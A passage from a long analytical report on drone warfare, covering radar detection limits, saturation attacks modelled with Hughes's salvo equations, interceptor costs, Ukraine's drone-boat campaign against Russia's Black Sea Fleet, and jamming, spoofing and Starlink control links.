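The missing equipment might not have saved anyone. A gun can't hit a drone that its crew hasn't detected. A system with its own radar might have detected the drone, but a steep dive leaves only seconds to fire. Overhead cover works without warning, and a US official told The Intercept (2026) that the lack of it had caused the casualties. The Pentagon had published advice on nets and hardened roofs in January, according to an ABC News report carried by the radio station KJLH. A roof built in a few days might not have stopped a Shahed's warhead. Still, sending dozens of people back into one building with no overhead cover was a mistake commanders could have avoided without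 new technology.

### How defenders fail to see a drone

Radar works roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and distant. Over flat ground, a radar can see a drone at a distance of about

*d* ≈ 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *d* is the distance in kilometres, *h*₁ is the height of the radar antenna in metres and *h*₂ is the height of the drone in metres. With the antenna at 10 metres, a drone flying at 3,000 metres comes into view about 240 kilometres away, and one flying at 50 metres only about 42 kilometres away. A propeller-driven Shahed at 185 kilometres an hour covers those 42 kilometres in 14 minutes. A jet-powered drone at 500 kilometres an hour would need five. Hills and buildings shorten the warning further.

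Many radars cannot detect objects directly overhead, so a drone that flies high and then dives steeply may go undetected in its last seconds. This could explain why the Army's sensors failed at Port Shuaiba, but the Army has not publicly given a reason.

Even when radar picks up a drone, somebody has to recognise it. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small outpost in Jordan. Officials first thought it had flown too low to detect, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the full investigation found an unknown object had appeared on a screen four minutes before the explosion. The night crew was watching an American drone land. Crew members recalled two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter, and nobody told the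 sleeping soldiers to take cover.

People at Tower 22 missed a warning, whereas the sensors at Port Shuaiba never gave one. The more basic problem at both sites was that senior officers considered them unlikely targets. Four months before the attack on Tower 22, the Army's regional command refused the base a better radar and a system that could shoot drones down. Only one such system was available, and troops in the United States needed it for training. It is reasonable to send scarce equipment to the places attacked most often, but an enemy who sees where it goes can then attack the places left less protected.

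More sensitive radars and quicker firing only partly help, because they also cause more false alarms and mistakes. In the first days of the Iran war, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait.

### When too many drones arrive at once

The best-known arithmetic for mass attacks comes from naval warfare. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, modelled two fleets that fire missiles at each other in bursts, or salvos. The defending fleet's losses from one salvo are:

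Δ*A* = (*βB* − *a*₃*A*) / *a*₁

*A* is the number of defending ships and *B* the number of attacking ships. Each attacking ship fires *β* well-aimed missiles, and each defending ship can destroy *a*₃ of them. It takes *a*₁ hits to put one defending ship out of action, and Δ*A* is the number of defending ships the salvo puts out of action, which can't be less than zero or more than *A*. In this equation, the defence destroys a fixed number of missiles and all the others hit. A matching equation gives the other fleet's losses.

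The first equation is enough to describe an attack on a base from distant launch sites. In this example, the base counts as one unit (*A* = 1) and can stop 20 drones per wave (*a*₃ = 20). That limit might come from the number of loaded launchers or from how many drones the crew can deal with in the minutes available. A wave of 20 drones does no damage, and a wave of 25 scores five hits. If five hits are enough to put the base out of action, the attacker needs only a quarter more drones to go from doing no damage to disabling the base.

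People often assume instead that a defence stops a fixed percentage, and this gives very different results.

| Drones in the wave | Hits if the base can stop 20 | Average hits if it stops 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 30 | 5 |
| 200 | 180 | 20 |

A defence that stops 90 per cent of drones copes far better with large waves, but at least one drone usually gets through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 drones in a small wave is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 20, the defenders would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.7 per cent.

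Ukraine provides by far the most data. *UAV Saturation and Air Defense Adaptation* (Rázusová, 2026) covers 907 Shahed attacks between September 2022 and April 2026, in which Russia launched 87,041 drones. Ukrainian forces shot down 72 per cent of them. Another 15 per cent failed to reach their targets for other reasons, such as jamming or technical faults, so about 87 per cent did not get through.

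The share of drones stopped did not collapse in the biggest attacks, as it should have if Hughes's model described the whole country. It averaged 90 per cent in the smallest quarter of attacks, with about 11 drones each, then 85 and 84 per cent in the two middle quarters, and 88 per cent in the largest quarter, with about 245 drones each. Rázusová suggests that Ukraine uses more of its defences against the largest attacks.

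These figures are less reassuring for any one base. They are daily totals for all of Ukraine, so they can't show whether 30 drones overwhelmed a particular airfield in ten minutes. They come largely from the Ukrainian air force, and some of the drones counted were probably decoys, which do no damage but use up interceptors. Russia also concentrates its attacks. On 9 July 2025 it sent 728 drones and 13 missiles, most of them towards Kyiv, according to CSIS's *The New Salvo War*.

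The number of drones that get through can also grow rapidly while the percentage stopped changes much less. Ukraine stopped 95 per cent of the 409 drones recorded in the last months of 2022 and 86 per cent of the 54,796 recorded in 2025. The number that got through rose from 19 to more than 7,500.

American figures from the Iran war are harder to interpret. President Trump wrote in November that Iran had launched 8,000 to 9,000 attack drones and that only two had got through and killed Americans. He put the success rate against drones and missiles at 99.99 per cent. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Claims of Effective Defences Contrasted With Whistleblower's Account* points out that this counts every weapon that killed no Americans as a success, wherever it landed, so it is not an interception rate. Even counted that way, his drone figures give about 99.97 per cent.

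In a fuller version of the model, Hughes multiplies the defence by the defenders' alertness, a number between 0 and 1. If nobody notices the attack, alertness is zero, and a base that could stop 20 drones stops none. This is why one drone could do so much harm at Port Shuaiba. Hughes also found that a ship's staying power, its ability to take hits and keep fighting, depends less than its other qualities on how the battle goes or whether its commanders make mistakes. On land, staying power means roofs, bunkers and a second command post, which help even when the radar isn't working.

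### What it costs to stop a drone

A Patriot interceptor, the main missile American bases use against ballistic missiles, costs about $4 million. If a Shahed drone costs $35,000, the middle of the usual range of estimates, the defender spends about 114 times as much as the attacker. Crews often fire two interceptors at a target to be safe, which raises the ratio to about 229.

Comparing the cost of an interceptor with the cost of a drone leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed. Suppose a drone is heading for a $100 million radar, and a $4 million interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. Firing the interceptor saves $90 million on average, far more than it costs. By the same reasoning, a Patriot missile would have been worth its cost at Port Shuaiba, where six people died.

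But this only shows that one shot is worth taking, and a long war requires thousands. Firing one $4 million missile at each of about 8,500 Iranian drones would have cost $34 billion. In October, the Associated Press put the total cost of the war to the United States at $44 billion or more (MPR News, *Soldiers and Gold Star families press Army leadership*, 2026). The defenders must therefore have dealt with most of the drones in cheaper ways, or let some fall where they would do little harm.

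Defenders also run out of interceptors before they run out of money. Trump said Iran had fired about 2,000 ballistic missiles as well, and very few weapons can stop those. Some headed for Israel, which has its own interceptors, and some were probably not worth stopping. If American and Gulf crews fired two Patriots at each of only 500, a quarter of the total, they used 1,000. American industry made roughly 600 of the newest type in 2025. Exact stocks are secret, but on these assumptions the crews used well over a year's production. Every Patriot fired at a drone leaves one fewer for a ballistic missile, which can do far more damage.

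CSIS's *Drone Saturation* finds that Ukraine kept the overall exchange of costs in its favour but used up many of its expensive Western interceptors. Ukraine came to rely more on electronic warfare, which makes drones miss their targets without shooting them down.

Interceptor drones are now lowering the cost of stopping a drone. Radars or microphones detect an incoming drone, and a crew launches a small, fast drone towards it. The operator, or software on board, steers the interceptor over the last stretch until it rams the target or explodes beside it. Ukrainian models cost a few thousand dollars. The average cost of stopping one drone is the price of an interceptor divided by its chance of success. At $3,000 each and a one-in-three chance, that comes to $9,000, about a quarter of the price of a Shahed.

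Interceptor drones cover a small area, so a country needs many crews, and somebody has to detect the target first. A jet-powered Shahed may also be too fast for the interceptors, although its engine makes it more expensive.

The United States was slow to adopt interceptor drones. Before the war, Pentagon leaders rejected repeated recommendations from American officers in Germany to send Ukrainian ones to bases in the Middle East, according to Anews's summary of reporting by The Atlantic. On 6 March, five days after the Port Shuaiba strike, Trump turned down Ukrainian help. The next day, Burrows (2026) reported in *The U.S. is sending an AI-powered anti-drone system to the Mideast* that Washington was sending Merops, an interceptor-drone system that Ukraine had already used. Burrows also quoted a description of the American response to the Shaheds as "disappointing".

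Within about a month, American troops at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia were using Sky Map, a Ukrainian system that detects drones and directs interceptors against them, according to The Citizen's *US turns to Ukrainian counter-drone tech after Iran attacks*. The Pentagon had committed $350 million to drone defences for the war. That sum would buy fewer than 90 Patriot missiles, or more than 100,000 interceptor drones at $3,000 each.

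### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bomber bases

Distance does little to protect a base if an enemy can bring small drones close to it before launching them. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks, had them driven deep into Russia and, on 1 June 2025, launched them near several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones took off a few kilometres from the parked bombers, so they never had to cross Russia's border defences.

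Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Satellite photographs show about a dozen aircraft destroyed or badly damaged, which supports the lower American figures. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at two bases, and Russian officials later said they would repair the damaged ones.

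*2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2025) still repeated Ukraine's larger claim, giving the loss as "perhaps one-third" of the bombers. If 41 aircraft were about 34 per cent of the fleet, the fleet had about 120. On the American estimate, the attack hit at most a sixth of them and destroyed about a twelfth. Even that is a heavy loss, because Russia no longer builds most of these bombers. At $5,000 apiece, all 117 drones would have cost less than one Patriot missile, though this figure excludes the many months of planning and the risk to Ukraine's agents. Most of the bombers stood in the open, and simple shelters might have protected many of them from such small warheads.

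### Whether autonomy favours attack or defence

The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* (2025) argues that massed drones can overwhelm even the most advanced air defences. But FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) studies an attack in April 2024 in which several countries blunted a large salvo of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles that Iran sent at Israel.

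That defence had several layers. If two layers each stop 70 per cent of the drones that reach them, 9 per cent get past both, provided the layers fail independently. Layers that rely on the same radar picture can all fail together. Iran's drones also took hours to reach Israel, which gave several air forces time to intercept them. The defenders at Port Shuaiba had no such time, and Ukraine has to mount this kind of defence almost every night.

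None of these attacks needed drones that could choose their own targets. Greater autonomy would let an attacker launch more drones than it has operators for, time their arrival from several directions, and look for aircraft or radars that had moved since the last satellite picture. In Hughes's terms, it would raise *βB*, the number of well-aimed weapons. Defenders could use software to sort drones from birds and to guide many interceptors at once, which would raise their alertness and *a*₃. They can run that software on large computers with mains power, while an attacking drone has to carry its own computer and power supply.

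The attacker's main advantage is choosing where to strike. If ten bases can each stop 20 drones, the defender has paid for enough defenses to stop 200, but an attacker who sends 25 to one base still hits it five times. Warning usually comes too late to move interceptors from other bases.

In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) uses Hughes's equations to argue that cheap drones endanger any force that gathers in one place, whether it is attacking or defending, so troops should stay dispersed until they have to concentrate. He thinks asking whether drones favour attack or defence misses this point. But dispersal can make defence harder. The Army moved the 103rd to Port Shuaiba to spread its people out, and dozens of them ended up in one building at a site with fewer defences. Smaller groups are safer only if each also has cover and a working alarm.

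Attackers have the advantage against bases without sensors or roofs, whether or not the drones are autonomous. At bases with good detection and plenty of cheap interceptors, autonomy will probably help defenders more than attackers at first, because software can steer into an approaching drone more easily than it can find the right target on a crowded airfield. Defenders could lose this advantage if attackers switch to faster drones or learn to coordinate large swarms.

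Interceptor drones are now cheap enough to stock at many bases. If one interceptor in three succeeds, a defender needs about 750 to be ready for 25 drones at each of ten bases. At $3,000 each, they would cost $2.25 million, a little over half the price of one Patriot missile. It is harder to provide enough radars and crews to launch 75 interceptors from a single base within a few minutes, and autonomy could help defenders most with this problem.

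## Warships and crewed aircraft against uncrewed craft

Ukraine has almost no navy, yet its small drone boats have sunk several Russian warships and helped confine the Black Sea Fleet to the waters around its ports. Warships should be harder to hit than depots or headquarters because they can move and fight back, but nearly all of the ships sunk were in harbour, close to the coast or on a route that Ukraine could predict. The threat from drone boats to a fleet in the open ocean is much less clear.

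### Why a small boat threatens a large ship

Ukraine's Magura V5 is 5.5 metres long and rises only half a metre above the water, according to TWZ's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Navy Missile Corvette In Drone Boat Attack*. It cruises at 22 knots, can reach 42 knots (78 kilometres an hour) and carries up to 320 kilograms of explosives.

A ship's radar 15 metres above the sea could see a boat that low from almost 19 kilometres away, by the same formula that applies to low-flying drones. But the commander of Group 13, the Ukrainian intelligence unit that operates the Maguras, says in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025) that ships usually detect the boats at only a few kilometres. The horizon is therefore not the main problem. Pavlo Lakiychuk, a former navy captain, told the Kyiv Independent that waves break up the faint radar echo from such a small object. Sonar doesn't help much, because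 it listens for torpedo engines and these boats use water jets.

An uncrewed boat first spotted 3 kilometres away can reach a ship in about 2 minutes and 20 seconds at full speed. That may be long enough for the crew to deal with one boat, but Ukraine sends six to ten, from several directions. If a hit disables the guns on one side of the ship, operators can steer the remaining boats towards that side, according to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute.

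Having nobody aboard also makes the boats smaller and cheaper. *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea*, from the British think tank RUSI, explains that an uncrewed boat needs no cabins and, if it isn't coming back, only half the fuel. RUSI puts Ukraine's losses at about ten boats for each kill. At about $273,000 a boat, that comes to $2.7 million per ship. Ukraine can easily afford that, but few navies would send ten crews to their deaths for the same result.

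### How the *Ivanovets* sank

The *Ivanovets* was a 56-metre missile corvette, a small warship with a crew of up to 45. It often patrolled near Lake Donuzlav, a saltwater inlet in western Crimea. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group that worked with the units involved, describes how Magura boats took up positions along the expected patrol route and waited for darkness on 31 January 2024. A few stayed nearly 2 kilometres back as a reserve.

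The Russian crew noticed the boats late, then sped up, turned and opened fire with 30-millimetre guns that can fire about 4,000 rounds a minute and hit targets 5 kilometres away. *An Operational View on the USV Attacks in the Black Sea*, a study of the video by the retired Turkish rear admiral Özyurt, concludes that a gunner was probably aiming by hand, without an automatic lock. The Ukrainian operators zigzagged the boats and also seem to have steered them towards the splash of each miss, so that when the gunner corrected his aim, he missed again.

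The first uncrewed boat exploded near the stern of the *Ivanovets*. About 20 seconds later a second hit the port side towards the rear, and 10 seconds after that a third struck amidships. Each hit slowed the ship and made it easier to hit again. Later hits set off the ship's anti-ship missiles, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *A sinking fleet*. The ship rolled over and sank stern first.

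Accounts differ on how many boats this took. The Snake Island Institute says Ukraine used six. A pilot from the unit told CNN that it sent ten and that six hit (Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina, *A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis*). The video shows three hits, and a Russian Telegram channel also counted three. However, TWZ noticed that the last boat in the video drove into an existing hole. The two earlier hits on film were nearer the stern, so the video may leave out at least one hit.

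The institute values the ship at about $65 million, or 40 times the cost of six boats. With ten boats the ratio falls to about 24, which is still an excellent exchange for Ukraine.

Ukraine's intelligence chief told TWZ that the Russian rescue effort had apparently failed, but gave no death toll. Five weeks later, Magura boats sank the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* near the Kerch Strait. Denisova (2024) reported in *Military intelligence* that Ukrainian intelligence counted seven sailors killed, six injured and more than 50 evacuated.

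### How much of the fleet Russia has lost

The Snake Island Institute counts over 20 per cent of Russia's Black Sea Fleet as "destroyed or disabled". Ukraine's defence ministry says that about 30 per cent of the fleet's "combat assets" had been destroyed or seriously damaged by early 2026. Neither explains which ships make up the total. This affects the percentages, because Russia brought in six landing ships from other fleets just before the invasion, and some damaged ships have returned to service. Both sources are Ukrainian, though photographs or video confirm many of the individual losses.

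The table sorts the main losses on the ministry's list, which runs to April 2026, by the weapon responsible.

| Weapon | Destroyed or beyond economic repair | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Cruiser *Moskva*; landing ships *Saratov*, *Novocherkassk* and *Minsk*; corvette *Tsiklon*; minesweeper *Kovrovets* | Submarine *Rostov-on-Don* |
| Drone boats | Corvette *Ivanovets*; landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*; patrol ship *Sergey Kotov*; two landing craft | Landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak*; patrol ship *Pavel Derzhavin*, which had already hit a mine; a missile corvette |
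| Several kinds of drone, or kind not stated | Minesweeper *Valentin Pikul* | Frigate *Admiral Makarov*; anti-submarine ships *Yeysk* and *Kasimov* |

Missiles did more of the damage to large ships. Amyot-Ariya (2026), in *One Tool Among Many*, sorted Russian losses up to May 2026 by weapon and tonnage. Drone boats made more strikes than any other weapon, but missiles were best at both hitting and sinking ships of over 1,000 tonnes. Aerial drones destroyed nine vessels of under 100 tonnes and nothing larger. (The *Valentin Pikul* was larger, but Amyot-Ariya puts strikes by unidentified drones in a separate category.)

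Ukrainian drone boats sank three substantial Russian warships within five weeks in early 2024, so Amyot-Ariya's conclusion that drone boats "are not ship killers" is too strong. But two missiles sank the largest warship Russia lost, the *Moskva*, months before Ukraine first attacked with drone boats.

### A fleet that stays near port

Missile strikes started the Russian fleet's move away from Sevastopol, its main base in Crimea. After strikes there in September 2023, ship traffic in the port fell by 18 per cent, while traffic further east rose by more than 20 per cent, according to the Snake Island Institute. Ukraine then sent drone boats after the ships, to places its land-based missiles could not reach at the time. Russia moved almost all the fleet's major ships to Novorossiysk, on the eastern shore of the Black Sea, and cut back its patrols.

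Ukraine can stop Russian warships from using most of the Black Sea safely, which helped it to reopen its grain exports. The Group 13 commander said in an interview carried by The Independent that, by December 2025, Russian warships often went no more than 40 kilometres from port to fire missiles before turning back. His claim in Militarnyi's *Russia has no significant capabilities to use naval drones* that Ukraine controlled more than 90 per cent of the sea is an overstatement, because Ukraine has few ships of its own to send out and Russian ships can still fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from just outside their ports.

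Russia closed harbours with floating booms, nets and sunken barges, and gave its most valuable transports two or more escorts. The Ukrainians learned to jump the booms at speed, or to blow up the first boat against a barrier so the others could get through, but they had fewer ships left to attack. The commander admitted in the Associated Press article *As sea drones force Russia to retreat* that the campaign had probably "reached a plateau" because Russia had adapted.

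### Drone boats that shoot down aircraft

Russia's best response was to hunt the boats from the air. In 2024 its helicopters and planes began to find and destroy them, and the Group 13 commander said the helicopters were at first a critical threat. Ukraine responded by putting air-to-air missiles on some of its boats. On 31 December 2024, missiles from these boats shot down two Mi-8 helicopters and damaged a third.

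On 2 May 2025, three Magura V7 boats approached Novorossiysk while two Su-30 fighters patrolled at low altitude. One boat lured the jets in by showing its wake and engine heat. When the first jet descended, the operator of another boat turned its hull towards the jet and fired a heat-seeking missile, which hit despite the jet's flares. A third boat shot down the second jet a few minutes later. CSIS calls this the first time a sea drone shot down fighter aircraft.

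The details come from Ukrainian intelligence, and accounts of the missile type have changed twice. The Snake Island Institute estimates that the boats and missiles cost about $2.8 million and that the two jets were worth $100 million.

The boats' missiles have a short range, so a pilot can avoid them by staying high or far away. But the Group 13 commander says that bombs and missiles fired from a distance usually miss, and that planes often go home with nothing left to fire. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, a boat with a missile protects the others around it even when it never fires.

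The uncrewed boats remain most vulnerable to aircraft, as RUSI noted. Russia now sends more reconnaissance and FPV drones after them, which puts no pilots at risk. In December 2025 a Russian drone unit published footage that it said showed a drone destroying a missile-armed Magura.

### Russia's drone boats and attacks from underwater

Russia has built at least half a dozen types of drone boat, many influenced by Ukrainian designs, according to The Strategist's *Copying Ukraine, Russia has begun using uncrewed boats at sea* (2026). In August 2025 Russia claimed its first success, the sinking of the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship *Simferopol* near the mouth of the Danube. It has since found few targets because Ukraine has few large ships. On the Dnipro River, Russian drone boats have laid mines to stop Ukrainian supply boats.

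Drone boats have also begun to fight each other. Zoria (2026), in *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud*, reported the Ukrainian navy's claim that one of its Sargan 3000 boats defeated a Russian drone boat in November 2026, the second such win for that type. The same type had already sunk the Izumrud, a crewed ship, in July.

Underwater drones can avoid both radar and gunfire. The Strategist reports that one hit a moored Russian submarine in December 2025, within weeks of Moscow ordering ports to check the hulls of foreign ships for explosives. Ukraine's defence ministry instead says that a fast surface drone hit the submarine near the entrance to Sevastopol Bay on 15 December, while aerial drones distracted the defences. But the ministry's own picture shows an explosion beside a pier, which fits a moored submarine better than one at the entrance to a bay.

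The ministry credits a group of underwater drones with crippling a missile corvette off Novorossiysk in August 2025. If that is accurate, booms and machine guns will not be enough to protect a harbour. But underwater drones are harder to control because radio barely travels through seawater. They have to navigate on their own, trail a cable or come close to the surface.

### From Novorossiysk to Benghazi

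In 2026 Ukraine got past the plateau by attacking Novorossiysk with many more drones and by striking Russian ships in other seas. On 2 March more than 200 drones attacked the port, sinking the *Valentin Pikul*. In April another large attack hit the missile launchers of the *Admiral Makarov*. In June drones badly damaged the corvette *Boykiy* at Kronstadt, near St Petersburg. In November, according to a Russian Telegram channel cited in The Insider's *Russian missile ship damaged in Ukrainian drone attack in Gulf of Finland*, drones hit the missile ship *Naro-Fominsk* in the Gulf of Finland, killing and wounding an unknown number of people.

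On 22 November, drone boats sank the corvette *Merkury* as it refuelled in Benghazi, Libya, more than 1,600 kilometres from the front. *How Ukraine destroyed Russian warship from 1,000 miles away* (Cook, 2026) reports that the ship entered service in 2023 and cost an estimated $200 million. Satellite images in *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) show it capsized beside the dock.

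Zelensky said Ukraine had used seven boats against the *Merkury* and a cargo ship, while Libyan military sources claimed to have intercepted more than 20 that evening. Reports of casualties also conflict. Al Jazeera's sources said Russians and Libyans had died, according to The Insider's *Russian and Libyan nationals killed in drone attack on Russian Navy corvette*. Medical sources told Reuters that ten people had minor injuries, according to IBTimes UK's *Putin's Warship Sinks After Suspected Ukrainian Drone Strike*.

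Libyan officials said two boats hit the *Merkury* and the defenders destroyed at least four. If a defence has a two-in-three chance of stopping each boat, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 9 per cent chance of stopping all six.

Libyan officials also said the boats had come from a base in western Libya, but Ukraine's security service said they came from a mothership, a larger vessel that carries drone boats close to their target. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*, think the mothership claim is more likely than not to be true, but note that Ukraine would have good reason to mislead about it. If it is true, a drone boat's range matters much less, because a ship can carry it almost anywhere.

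### Whether it would work in the open ocean

The Black Sea is enclosed, and Russia has few ports there. Özyurt estimates that the uncrewed boats needed at least four to six hours to reach their targets from Odesa. In six hours, a ship sailing at 15 knots can travel 167 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 87,000 square kilometres. Near Crimea, the coastline and the ships' usual movements narrowed the search. In the open ocean, a satellite or aircraft would have to keep tracking the ship and sending its position to the boats.

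The boats would also have to catch the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute says the Magura is about six knots faster than a ship like the *Ivanovets*, but TWZ gives 42 knots for the boat and 41 for the ship. At a difference of one knot, a boat 3 kilometres behind would need more than an hour and a half to catch up. The *Ivanovets* didn't have room for such a chase if it was inside the inlet, as the Naval Institute believes, but the Snake Island Institute places the attack near the inlet's mouth.

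Steven Wills, a former US Navy officer, puts more of the blame on the Russians. Writing for CEPA, an American think tank, he argues that their ships sailed alone, fired sporadically and seemed to give up after a single hit. He says Western crews post extra lookouts and machine-gun teams and use aircraft to find small boats early. But his evidence is video that Ukraine edited. Özyurt, who watched footage of the same attack on the *Ivanovets*, thought its crew had fought to the end. Russian mistakes probably made the early sinkings easier, but they don't explain why aircraft, booms and escorts failed to make the sea safe again.

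The Iran war has provided little evidence about the open ocean. In July 2026 the United States used drone boats in combat for the first time, when three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility, a fixed target on shore (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). In September Iran claimed to have damaged two American warships, but US Central Command said they had evaded the attack (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran attacks US naval drone following American strikes on tankers*). That report doesn't specify what weapons Iran used. On 29 November American forces destroyed an Iranian drone boat that they suspected of laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz (Newsweek, *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly*).

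Even unarmed uncrewed craft can get people killed. American forces destroyed two small Iranian boats that were trying to seize a Saildrone, an 8-metre surveillance craft, according to Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026). Iranian state media had reported what was probably the same incident as an attack on two fishing boats that left several fishermen missing.

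No drone boat is confirmed to have sunk an escorted warship under way in the open ocean. A fleet far from land, with aircraft overhead and room to manoeuvre, is probably much safer from small drone boats than Russia's fleet was off Crimea. But its ships still have to pass through straits and enter port for fuel, and an attacker knows to look for them there.

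## What happens when the control link is attacked

Operators remotely steered most of the drone boats off Crimea and the FPV drones near Pokrovsk. An enemy who breaks the control link can stop a machine without hitting it. Jammers do this with noise and spoofers with false signals. Hackers can break into the accounts that drone crews use, and the company that provides a connection can restrict it, as Russia and Ukraine both learned in 2026.

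### What a remote machine needs from outside

| Signal | Where it comes from | What usually happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | The operator's transmitter | A camera drone hovers, lands or flies back to its starting point. A simple FPV drone stops its motors and crashes. A drone boat may stop and drift, or hold its last course |
| Video | A transmitter on the machine | The operator can still steer but can't see where the machine is going |
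| Position | Navigation satellites | The machine estimates its position from its own motion sensors, and the error grows with time |

Designers decide in advance what a machine does when it loses contact with its operator, but that response often depends on another signal. A camera drone needs to know its position to fly home. If the enemy also blocks satellite navigation, a simple model can only hover and drift with the wind. If the drone does get home, an enemy tracking it may find its crew.

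### The arithmetic of jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a receiver is using. What matters is how strong the noise is compared with the genuine signal when both reach the receiver. For equal antennas in open air, the ratio is:

*J*/*S* = (*P*ⱼ/*P*ₛ) × (*d*ₛ/*d*ⱼ)²

*J* is the power of the noise at the drone's receiver, and *S* is the power of the operator's signal there. *P*ⱼ is the jammer's transmit power, and *P*ₛ is the operator's. *d*ⱼ is the distance from the jammer to the drone, and *d*ₛ is the distance from the operator to it. The formula squares the distances because a radio signal spreads over a larger area as it travels.

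If a jammer 1 kilometre from the drone and an operator 10 kilometres away transmit at equal power, the noise reaching the drone is 10², or 100, times as strong as the commands. To match it, the operator would need 100 times the power, or a relay drone 1 kilometre from the attacking one. If the jammer is on the target and the drone gets within 100 metres, the ratio rises to 10,000. Jamming is therefore strongest just before impact, which is why armies want terminal guidance.

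The same jammer affects the video much less. The video receiver is beside the operator, roughly 10 kilometres from the jammer, so the ratio there is only about 1. The operator may therefore still see the target after losing control of the drone.

Even a ratio of 100 doesn't always break a link, because many radios hop rapidly between channels. A jammer that has to cover 100 channels at once can put only a hundredth of its power into each, which brings the ratio back down to 1. Jammers also reveal their position by transmitting, and they can cut off drones on their own side.

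Satellite navigation is easier to jam than the control link because the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 20 kilometres from the drone would be a million times as strong when it arrived. Satellites focus their signals on the Earth, but this makes up for only a small part of the difference.

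### False positions

Jamming leaves a receiver without a position, which the drone's software can detect. Spoofing gives the receiver a false position, and the drone may fly off course without detecting a problem. Spoofing is most useful against drones that fly to fixed coordinates, such as the basic Shahed. If false signals shift a Shahed's apparent position by 2 kilometres, it will miss by about 2 kilometres. An FPV operator who steers by camera may not notice the spoofing.

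In late 2024, dozens of Shaheds strayed into Belarus, Russia's ally, and Ukrainian spoofing probably sent some of them there. Russia has since fitted antennas that can reject signals from the direction of a jammer or spoofer. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), Russian forces probably began using Shaheds with cameras, radio modems and these antennas in June 2025.

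It is hard to say how many Shaheds electronic warfare stops. In Rázusová's data, 15 per cent failed without being shot down, but some of those had engine failures or other faults.

### Drones on a cable

Some FPV drones unwind a thin glass fibre behind them instead of using radio. Commands and video travel along the fibre as light, so nobody can jam them, and the operator keeps a clear picture down to the ground. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian crews have left such drones lying near Ukrainian supply routes as "sleepers" and activated them when a target approached.

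A fibre-optic drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and the spool takes up weight that could be used for explosives or a larger battery. Trees, wires and passing vehicles can snag or break the fibre, so circling or turning back is risky. An enemy may be able to follow the fibre towards the crew. Nets, shotguns and interceptors also work against these drones. These drawbacks help to explain why Ukraine still flies most of its short-range drones by radio (*How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint).

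In the summer and autumn of 2025, Russia used fibre-optic control and better targeting equipment on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made partly of plywood and foam. Its crews hit vehicles 20 to 50 kilometres behind the front. To strike moving targets further away, they needed a wireless link that resisted jamming.

### How Russia gained and lost Starlink

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, offered such a link. Its terminals aim a narrow beam at satellites overhead and pick up little noise from the ground, so the formula for equal antennas doesn't apply. SpaceX doesn't offer the service in Russia, but The Insider's *No connection* (2026) traces evidence of illegal Russian use back to 2024. Middlemen imported the terminals and opened accounts in the names of people in third countries.

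Russian crews began mounting Starlink terminals on Molniya drones in late 2025. A Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *Russian Drone Attacks Drop 15% Due To Starlink Cutoff* (Low, 2026) cites Ukrainian military estimates of $500 to $800 for the drone and $300 to $500 for the terminal. By those estimates, an operator far from the front could hit a moving truck with equipment costing at most $1,300. In January 2026, Russian drones attacked vehicles on the highway from Pavlohrad to Pokrovsk, where a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist counted at least six trucks destroyed in two days. On 27 January, drones hit a passenger train in Kharkiv region, killing at least five people. Russian operators may have steered those drones through Starlink.

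SpaceX acted within days, at Ukraine's request. By 31 January it had set terminals in Ukraine to lose their connection above about 75 to 90 kilometres an hour. This was just below the cruising speed of the drones Russia was using, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions*. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a list of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through the Delta map system, and civilians through public service centres. SpaceX disconnected terminals that were not on the list. The Institute for the Study of War dates the cut-off to 1 February, while OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* gives 5 February, probably because SpaceX introduced the restrictions in stages.

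### What the cut-off changed

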